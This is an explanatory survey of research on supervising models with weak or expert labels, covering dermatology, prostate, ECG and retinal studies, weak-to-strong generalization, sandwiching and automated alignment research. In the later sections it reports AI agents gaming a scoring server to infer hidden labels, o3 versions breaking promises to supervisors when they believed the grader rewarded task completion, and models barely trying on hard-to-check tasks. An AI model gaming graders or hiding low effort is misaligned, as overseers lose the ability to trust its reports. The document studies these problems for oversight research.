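| | Accuracy against biopsies | Accuracy against the dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on biopsies | 73.8% | 64.5% |
| Network trained on the majority's verdicts | 64.2% | 75.0% |
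| The dermatologists' majority | 65.1% | – |

The dermatologists were right on 65.1% of these lesions, so a perfect model would score only 65.1% if it were graded against their verdicts. The network trained on biopsies scores about ten points lower than the network trained on dermatologists' verdicts when both are graded against those verdicts, but about ten points higher when both are graded against biopsies.

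The network trained on the dermatologists' verdicts did no better than the dermatologists. Its performance gap recovered, meaning the share of the distance from the dermatologists to a network trained on true labels that it closed, was about zero. We would expect this if the majority vote of 21 dermatologists had already cancelled most of their independent errors, leaving mainly shared errors for the network to learn. The network may also have had too few training images to cancel the errors that remained. The network trained on biopsies beat the dermatologists, but only because it had better labels than they could have supplied.

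The best evidence that a model trained on experts' readings can surpass the experts comes from prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the disease by estimating from slides how much of the tumour shows each of three growth patterns, numbered 3, 4 and 5 in Gleason grading. They then use these estimates to assign one of five grade groups. Two pathologists give different grades in 30–50% of cases, so training on their grades could average out many errors, as long as the errors are independent.

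Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, trained a network on 112 million patches of slides that pathologists had annotated with Gleason patterns. They then ran it on slides from men who had their prostates removed at a hospital in Graz, Austria, which had not supplied any of the training slides. The original pathology reports gave a grade for 1,517 of the men, 53 of whom later died of prostate cancer.

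The team used the C-index to measure how well the grades predicted these deaths. The C-index is a version of the AUC for patients followed for different lengths of time, and is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher risk score died first. It was 0.87 for the network and 0.79 for the grades in the reports, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). Pathologists had put 436 men in the three highest grade groups. The network placed 181 of them in its two lowest risk groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer.

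However, the team also used outcomes. The network calculated the percentage of each man's tumour that had each pattern, and the team fitted a formula to the deaths to turn these percentages into a risk score. They scored each man with a formula fitted to all the others, so his own outcome did not affect his score. They also report broadly similar results when they converted the percentages directly into grade groups, as pathologists do, so the fitted formula probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

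A more serious problem is that the pathologists who wrote the reports in Graz were not the ones who taught the network. Specialists in urological pathology grade more consistently than other pathologists, and their grades predict outcomes better. If the teachers were better graders than the pathologists in Graz, the network could have beaten the reports without surpassing its teachers. Settling this would require the teachers to grade the same men's slides, so that the C-index of their grades could be compared with the network's.

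The network's advantage may come from thoroughness. It classified every patch of prostate tissue on about 30 slides per man and calculated exact percentages, while a pathologist estimates them by eye. A network trained on experts' readings can therefore outperform those experts by applying their knowledge more consistently, even if it has learned no new sign of dangerous cancer.

Researchers can find new signs by developing grades directly from patients' outcomes. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a system of four risk groups based on 2,647 patients who had their prostates removed. The system predicted outcomes better than the usual five grade groups. Developing it required at least ten years of follow-up, whereas a pathologist can annotate a slide as soon as the laboratory has prepared it.

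## Experiments that supervise with weak labels and grade with true ones

Hekler's team trained a network on dermatologists' verdicts and graded it against biopsy results that the dermatologists had not seen. Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI systems use the same design for a more general problem. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably judge to be safe or unsafe to run.

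Researchers cannot measure how well supervision worked if nobody can check the answers. They therefore study a smaller version of the problem on tasks with known answers. A weaker party supervises a stronger model without seeing the known answers, which the researchers use to grade the result.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed doing this with people. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been trained on far more medical text than most people ever read but by default tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra suggested recruiting one group who know less about a subject than the model and another who know more. The first group tries to get answers from the model that are as good as the second group's. It can use the model for help but gets none from the second group, which only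 judges the result at the end. She called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified form of this experiment with a chatbot made by Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without its help. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level, and others from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The data sets' answer keys replaced the expert judges.

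| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman's participants did better with the model than they or the model did alone, but the cardiologists who received EchoNext's output did worse than the network alone. A likely reason is that Bowman's participants could check some of what the model told them. For example, they asked it for a quotation from the story and then looked up the passage. The cardiologists had only the network's output and a trace in which they could barely see the disease.

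Participants were still overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time. They also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Supervisors of a system that outperforms everyone would not have those answers. On each task, the team excluded one of the five participants because that person did better alone than the model.

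Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. If no such experts exist, as in telling male from female retinas, an objective label can replace them.

### Weak models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the supervisor of a large one. Each experiment had three training runs:

1. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. Its predictions, including the wrong ones, are the weak labels.
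2. They trained the large model on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it could do. This score is the strong ceiling.

They then scored all three models against true labels and calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones, and 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the small model GPT-2 answered 64.7% of a set of science questions correctly. The much larger Qwen-14B scored 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on true ones, so the PGR is (77.9 − 64.7)/(93.4 − 64.7), or 0.46. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same two models had a PGR of only 0.04.

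The PGR can also be negative. In Hekler's study, the network trained on the dermatologists' verdicts did slightly worse than the dermatologists, so the PGR was (64.2 − 65.1)/(73.8 − 65.1), or −0.10.

A large model can do better than the labels it learns from partly because some of the supervisor's errors cancel out. Burns and colleagues instead emphasise that a large language model has already learned a great deal from text, so the weak labels only need to draw out abilities it already has.

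GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks. The conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were closer in size.

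The worst results came from reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer. The PGR was roughly 10% and almost never above 20%. This task is the closest to real supervision, because developers use such models to train chatbots. But the "true" labels were judgment labels, recording people's preferences, so a student that recognised good answers better than the raters did would have scored lower for disagreeing with them.

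A confidence loss improved the results on language tasks. Ordinary training moves the student's prediction towards the weak label. The confidence loss moves it towards a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own prediction, after rounding the student's prediction to yes or no. If the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3 and the student puts it at 0.9, equal weights give a target of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep its "yes". For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

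The method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. When Lang and colleagues applied the method to their yes-or-no questions, the student scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%.

### Using fewer labels, or critiques

Later work has mostly tried to use weak labels more selectively. Lang and colleagues trained the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a given question. If the estimate is above 0.8, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise they use the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this raised the PGR from 0.46 to 0.65 on the science questions and from 0.04 to 0.15 on the yes-or-no questions. But the student learned to make these estimates from true answers in other data sets, so the method needs some tasks with known answers.

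*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a related method that uses a network's internal activations to pick out the weak labels that are probably correct. According to its literature review, confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the new examples differ from the earlier ones.

More weak labels do not solve this problem. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), adding more teacher-labelled examples can eventually eliminate the student's gain, as has also happened in experiments with language models.

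In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model supervises by criticizing the strong model's answers instead of labeling them, and the strong model then revises its answers. A comment such as "you have missed a condition" can help even if the weak model could not solve the problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

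Much of the gain on IFEval may come simply from revising the answer. In another test, the team gave the model 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was correct. The model scored 77.8% without critiques, 90.8% with them, and 88.0% when the team deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the version that trains the strong model, the team kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so the training depended on true answers as well as on the weak critic.

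### AI agents that research weak supervision

In April 2026, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents the whole research problem of using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a data set of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own workspace but sharing findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

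One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a pattern that separates true from false answers. The pattern doesn't show which side is true, so the method treats the side that agrees with most of the weak labels as true. It then gives more weight to examples where the pattern and the weak labels agree.

The agents' results carried over only partly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method made the coding results worse. Wen's team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and found an improvement of 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

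The agents also found ways to cheat. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score. They worked out the true labels of the five examples they were least sure of by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of learning from the weak labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But every score computed from true labels reveals a little about them, so a method needs a final test on data not used to develop it.

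In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix alignment failures, such as deception, in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The study tests a weaker model as a researcher rather than as a judge, because an objective benchmark decided whether the fixes worked, according to the full report, Anthropic (2026).

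### Noisy labels in medical imaging

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, tested weak labels on three collections of medical images. The weak labels came from BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text. It can label an image without training on the task, by comparing the image with a written description. The team then trained smaller networks on mixtures of BiomedCLIP's labels and true ones.

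The "true" labels come from different sources. Pathologists marked the tumour on the tissue slides. Biopsies settled many of the skin diagnoses, and doctors' judgment settled others. Software extracted the chest X-ray findings from radiologists' reports. Only the skin collection therefore has a substantial share of labels that don't depend on experts reading the images, so the other two tests mostly measure how close a network comes to the experts.

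| Images | Task | Wrong weak labels | True labels beyond which weak labels stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue | Spread of breast cancer, yes or no | 27.2% | About 100 |
| Skin lesions | Eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 20 to 50 |
| Chest X-rays | 14 findings, or none | 28.3% | 250 to 500 |

On the tissue images, BiomedCLIP itself had an AUC of 0.84. This is how the trained networks did with and without 50,000 of its labels:

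| True labels | AUC with true labels only | AUC with weak labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The weak labels moved every network towards BiomedCLIP's own performance, which helped networks that would have done worse without them and harmed those that would have done better. With 0.97 as the ceiling, the network with 10 true labels has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only about 0.05. Student size made little difference. Six designs with 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.84 and 0.87.

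This does not contradict the better results with language models. The students were smaller than their supervisor, BiomedCLIP, which has about 400 million parameters. Most had also been pretrained on everyday photographs, so they had probably learned little about tumours that the weak labels could bring out.

The study shows how much the type of label error matters. The team replaced BiomedCLIP's labels for the tissue images with true labels corrupted at random to the same error rate, 27.2%. With 10 true labels in the mixture, the AUC was 0.95 with random errors and 0.84 with BiomedCLIP's. BiomedCLIP makes the same mistake on similar images, so its errors do not cancel out.

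On the chest X-rays, random errors were worse, because most findings are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a certain finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 143 of the 200 correctly labeled, but wrongly labels about 2,773 of the others as having the finding. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, but an abnormal X-ray is more likely than a normal one to show any given finding.

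The team used the same abnormality score as the label for "no finding", even though a high score means the opposite. Networks trained almost entirely on those labels had an AUC of 0.28 for "no finding", much worse than chance. Reversing their scores would give 0.72. A supervisor who is reliably wrong therefore provides information, but discovering that the answers need reversing requires some true labels.

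Xu and colleagues recommend first training a network on 10 to 50 true labels alone, then adding weak labels only if that network does worse than the weak labeller. This check correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 comparisons, but it can't be used in a field that has no true labels.

### Clinicians as the weak supervisor

In these medical experiments the supervisor was a network, so they don't show what happens when people make the errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having people label examples outside their expertise, and judging a patient's sex from a retinal photograph is a good candidate. After the 15-minute lesson, people would judge about 62% of single photographs correctly, against about 91% for a network like Google's. Researchers could have people who have had the lesson label photographs, train a network on those labels, and score it against the patients'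 records. An accuracy of 76.5%, halfway between 62% and 91%, would be a PGR of 0.5.

Such experiments on medical images would avoid two weaknesses that Burns and colleagues see in their own experiments. First, small models may make different errors from people. Second, language models are trained on many human answers to the kinds of question that researchers test them on, which may make it artificially easy to draw out their abilities. By contrast, a network pretrained on unlabelled retinal photographs has not been trained on human judgements of patients' sex.

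But the experiment would need many photographs. With as few as Delavari's team had, even a model trained on true labels would do little better than the people supplying the weak ones, so there would be almost no gap to recover. Labeling as many as Korot's team used would take people about 480 hours at ten seconds each, although pretraining might reduce the number of photographs needed.

Ophthalmologists who have not had the lesson would be no use as supervisors. If their labels are no better than coin tosses, the network has nothing to generalize from. A classical result that Xu and colleagues cite shows how quickly labels lose value as they approach chance. If a share η of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, each label is worth roughly (1 − 2η)² of a true one:

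| Correct labels | Value of each label | Labels needed to match one true label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 3 |
| 62% | 0.058 | 17 |
| 54% | 0.0064 | 156 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model, a strong student can approach perfect accuracy from weak labels that look almost like random guesses. This doesn't contradict the last row, because the labels in the proof approach chance as the data grow but still carry a small signal, and the student has enough of them to extract it.

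The ophthalmologists' 51.6% could reflect a signal of this kind. With 2,600 judgments, chance alone would typically shift the result by about one percentage point, so 51.6% is compatible with both guessing and a slight ability. Even if it were their true rate, about 1,000 of their judgments would be needed to match one true label.

Labels no better than chance would also be useless for a network that had already learned to separate male from female retinas on its own. The method of Anthropic's agents uses the weak labels to decide which group is male and which is female, so with random labels it would swap the two half of the time. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model that was better than random on their tasks.

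The most informative tasks are therefore those on which clinicians are partly right and a network trained on hard labels does clearly better. These include recognising sex from a retinal photograph after the lesson, structural heart disease from an ECG, melanoma from a photograph and swelling of the central retina from a fundus photograph. Of the studies of these tasks described earlier, only Hekler's also trained a network on clinicians' answers, and it had few images. Low EF would suit a larger experiment, because physicians can partly recognise it from an ECG and Columbia's public data set has more than 70,000 ECGs paired with echocardiograms. Cardiologists could label some of these ECGs without seeing the echocardiograms, and one network could learn from their answers while another learned from the measured EF. Noise in the EF measurements would blur the comparison, since even a perfect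 network would be marked wrong on some patients near the cut-off. Researchers could reduce this problem by also reporting the scores without those patients.

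## Whether hard-label results can vouch for supervision by judgment alone

Suppose researchers ran this experiment and the network trained on cardiologists' answers turned out to read ECGs better than the cardiologists. They would know this only because the echocardiograms provided an answer key. Many medical decisions have no answer key, and neither does much of the other work that people now give to AI systems. To trust a model there because networks have beaten experts elsewhere, we need an argument with several steps:

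1. On some tasks with hard labels, networks trained on those labels do better than experts.
2. So the images hold information that experts miss and that networks can learn to use.
3. A model trained on experts' judgments can also learn to use such information, and is then right in cases where the experts are wrong. (This step needs support of its own.)
4. The same is true of tasks that have no hard labels.
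5. So a model that experts have trained and approved is usually right, even on questions that only experts can answer.

A network's success with true labels doesn't show that training on experts' judgments would work too, because the extra information came from the true labels. Echocardiograms identified which ECGs came from weak hearts, and a cardiologist who can't see the difference on an ECG can't provide those labels. In Hekler's study, the network trained on biopsy results outperformed the dermatologists, but the network trained on their verdicts did not.

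Weak-to-strong experiments support the step from hard-label results to supervision by judgment alone on some tasks, though the performance gap recovered (PGR) has ranged from below zero to almost 1. But nobody can directly test whether the results transfer to tasks without known answers.

### Three conditions for transfer

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, set out what such a transfer requires in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and which some developers hope to hand over to AI agents. It argues that the agents could produce convincing but wrong assessments of a system's safety even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone, because much of the work consists of "hard-to-supervise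 fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem, by contrast, is a crisp task, because experts can check the proof and agree on the result.

People can't reliably grade a hard-to-supervise task, so developers might train a model on a proxy task instead. In the paper's example, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues list three conditions for this to work:

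- The proxy and the real task are tightly coupled, so that good performance on one reliably indicates good performance on the other.
- They stay tightly coupled when conditions change from training to deployment.
- Performance itself holds up under that change.

A medical example would be using detection of low EF from an ECG as a proxy for deciding how to treat a frail patient with low EF. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper about the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, describes such a patient from a published case report. She was 87, had heart failure and took five drugs, though not reliably. Her ankles were swollen, her gait was unsteady and her EF had fallen below 40%.

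Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions from guidelines and other authoritative documents. It recommended more furosemide, which removes excess fluid, and two additional kinds of drug. Her physician had instead realised that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and that the furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium. The physician lowered the furosemide and replaced the diltiazem, which left her on no more drugs than before. The replacement successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. The case doesn't prove that OpenEvidence's plan would have failed, because she never received it.

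Accurate EF readings and good treatment plans seem unlikely to be tightly coupled here. OpenEvidence and the physician both knew the EF, so a better reading could not have removed the difference between their plans. Suppose a good plan requires both a correct EF and a sensible weighing of side effects, other illnesses and the patient's ability to take the drugs. If a system gets the EF right 90% of the time and the weighing right 60% of the time, independently, 54% of its plans are good. Perfect EF readings would raise that only to 60%.

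Success at detecting a disease can also be a poor measure of benefit to the patient. Kaul and Khurshid point out that, after randomised trials, screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer proved less worthwhile than doctors had expected. A sensitive test can find problems that never needed treatment.

The link between accurate reading and good judgment may also be closer in training than in use. In a middle-aged patient with no other illness, a low EF largely determines which drugs to start, so a system that simply recommended those drugs would look competent. In an 87-year-old who already takes five drugs, the same EF determines much less of the treatment, even if the system reads it just as accurately.

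Finally, performance on the proxy can drop, as it did for the Mayo Clinic's ECG network among the Russian volunteers. Researchers detected that drop with ultrasound scans, but they could not use a scan to find out how many of a system's treatment plans were poor.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about loose coupling than about changes between training and deployment, partly because developers can keep training a model on data from deployment. That works for EF because new echocardiograms provide new labels. For treatment, the new data would consist of doctors' opinions and the outcome of whichever treatment each patient received.

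Researchers could validate a proxy by learning enough about how training generalises to predict the result without grading the real task, or by finding better ways to grade the real task. Neither method exists yet for the hardest tasks.

### The case for transfer

The best argument for experiments on hard-label tasks is that they can rule out supervision methods. If a method can't train a network to outperform dermatologists when biopsies can confirm the result, there is little reason to trust it where biopsies don't exist. In one of Lang's tests, a student trained partly on its own confident answers did worse than its supervisor, and one of the best methods from Anthropic's agents made results on coding worse. Without true labels, both failures could have gone unnoticed.

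Success is weaker evidence, but it is still informative. Suppose a method works on 30 tasks drawn at random from a large pool. If it failed on 10% of the pool, the chance of 30 successes would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so we could be fairly confident that it fails on less than 10%.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is a prominent optimist on this question. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do. If so, people could supervise models that do the research better than they can.

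Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's models behaved much better by the end of 2025 than in the middle of the year, according to automated audits in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave and a separate model judges the result. The audit scores are also judgment labels, but he says that other tests and users' impressions agree with them. He also reports that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it worked on them for a good part of 2025.

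Leike also wrote that this was still alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed, saying in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

Leike remains optimistic because he thinks people can leave aligning such models to another model, as long as it is as good as they are at alignment research and they can trust it to do the work. Researchers could check its work because it would be in their own field. Much of the work can also be scored, for example by the performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak supervision. When the model can't tell which ideas are worth pursuing, it could try many and repeat the most interesting experiments.

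A commenter on the essay argued that this overlooks how science corrects its mistakes. Different research groups make different errors and criticise one another, while copies of one model tend to make the same errors. People also can't check the judgment calls separately, because these calls arise throughout the work, in choices such as what to plot or which pattern to report. Leike answered that people will go on checking the important results for some time and that most of these calls don't matter much. He conceded that performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's weakest points.

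Another reader objected that the PGR can be calculated but doesn't reflect the problem that matters. The objection is fair because a high PGR is always measured on a task with an answer key.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position in between. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, while conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people do so mainly by thinking about it. He expects automated experiments to help with conceptual research, but that also depends on how well the experimental results transfer.

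### Which tasks come with answers

The calculation with 30 tasks assumed a random draw from a pool that includes the tasks we care about, but tasks with hard labels are not a random sample of all tasks. They have such labels because an instrument measures the answer, a clerk recorded it, or the outcome arrives soon enough to be useful. Thirty successes on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about decisions whose correctness nobody can measure.

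Some tasks lack labels because obtaining them would be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person. Developers can make an AI system more profitable by starting with simulated trading, then letting it trade small sums and learning from each loss. They can't safely learn about a dangerously misaligned system by releasing it.

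In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, chiefly conceptual and writing tasks that no program can score. This is an impression from using the models, not a measurement. If it is correct, tests on checkable tasks would overestimate how hard models try on other tasks.

### Blind spots that people share

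Experts' approval is also weak evidence when the experts make the same mistakes, as Hekler's dermatologists probably did. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, which physicists in the 19th century widely believed in without evidence. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have approved a model's answers if they assumed the aether existed and marked them down if they did not. Experiments eventually corrected the mistake, but a field without such experiments has no similar way to discover its mistakes.

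Combining many pieces of evidence doesn't help if they all rest on the same mistake. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are wrong whenever it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Readers who don't notice the shared assumption would be far too confident.

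Training on people's approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers notice 80 of the errors. Training that penalises the errors they notice could eliminate all 80. The reviewers would then find no errors, but 20 answers would still be wrong.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that instead of what its developers intended. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI looked for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used versions of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

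They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, written as if their contents were true. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

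| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the versions tested were not the ones OpenAI released.

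If a grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that only follows its grader behave the same way, so a good score can't distinguish them. Similarly, a good AUC can't distinguish a network that detects pneumonia from one that recognises which hospital the image came from. Networks that read ECGs receive little more than the trace and have no information about who will score them, so their success doesn't show how a model that can reason about its graders will behave.

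### What evaluation by judgment looks like in medicine

Many medical AI systems are judged only by clinicians. In OpenAI's HealthBench test, for example, the model GPT-4.1 scores chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria that clinicians specified. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with each other.

Kaul and Khurshid examined what this shows about accuracy. They took the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

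| | Both clinicians said yes | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 said yes** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1 said no** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with a given clinician 78.5% of the time, and the two clinicians agreed with each other 75.4% of the time. By that measure, it did as well as a clinician.

All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If they were right in those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the others, its accuracy would be 66.2% and the clinicians' would be about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was right in every case, the clinicians' accuracy would be 78.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but both fit the table exactly. GPT-4.1's accuracy could even be below 66.2%, because all three could be wrong in some of the cases where they agreed.

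Clinicians may also rely on guidelines more when grading answers than when treating patients. Kaul and Khurshid found that in HealthBench Professional, a related test, about 86% of the grading criteria about clinical facts or decisions followed directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies estimate that doctors' actual care follows guidelines only 55–60% of the time. Some of that difference is probably due to outdated knowledge, but some may be good judgment, as with the 87-year-old patient.

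Replacing clinicians with official documents creates other errors. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a question about a real patient whose repeated pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They ran two automatic checks from an existing benchmark, in which a language model compares the proposed answer with the drug's official label. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. The label describes approved uses, and this wasn't one of them. When the researchers also supplied the case report, the model chose the right answer.

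Such reference standards are common. An earlier review collected 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of which nominally concerned treatment. Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of the 789 relied on guidelines or human opinion, and only 16 provided a reusable treatment test that used real outcomes.

### One experiment, two reference standards

The choice between two sets of experts can also change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI system's advice and once without, in random order and at least 28 days apart. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which Hill's team also used.

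The researchers deliberately used a mediocre AI system that agreed with the collection's labels on 35 of the 50 images. They scored the students against those labels and then against the judgments of a new panel of a radiologist and two radiology trainees. The panel considered 23 images too doubtful to call either way, so the main analysis left them out.

| Reference standard | Images | Students alone | Students with AI |
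|---|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The first gain was statistically significant. The second was not significant in the main analysis, though two other tests showed a small benefit. The panel judged that 21 of the 27 images showed arthritis, so calling every knee arthritic would have been right 77.8% of the time.

Most of the difference came from the 23 doubtful images, which the panel could not classify. After seeing the AI system's advice on these images, the students changed 116 answers to match the collection's label and 26 away from it. The system had learned from the same collection's labels, so its advice moved students towards those labels. Counting the doubtful images as all healthy or all arthritic didn't restore a significant gain.

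The panel may not be closer to the truth. Its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grade, with a kappa of 0.18, and they tended to give higher grades than the collection did. The students aren't a substitute for clinicians. Still, the study shows that the same answers can support different conclusions about whether an AI system helps, depending on which experts the researchers treat as correct.

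### Asking experts what the answer is not

One partial remedy is to ask experts an easier question. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't the heart. This is a complementary label, which rules out one option without identifying the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels alone.

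For a question with K possible answers, the researchers assign one specialist to each answer. They choose a specialist at random for each question and ask whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist says no, they check whether the model chose the rejected answer. A model's wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options, so only one wrong answer in K − 1 is caught on average. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the rejected answer, then

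accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and a model avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. It chooses the rejected answer in 10% of cases, which implies a total error rate three times as high, or 30%.

To estimate accuracy as precisely as a normal test does, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels for each ordinary one, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 labels with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

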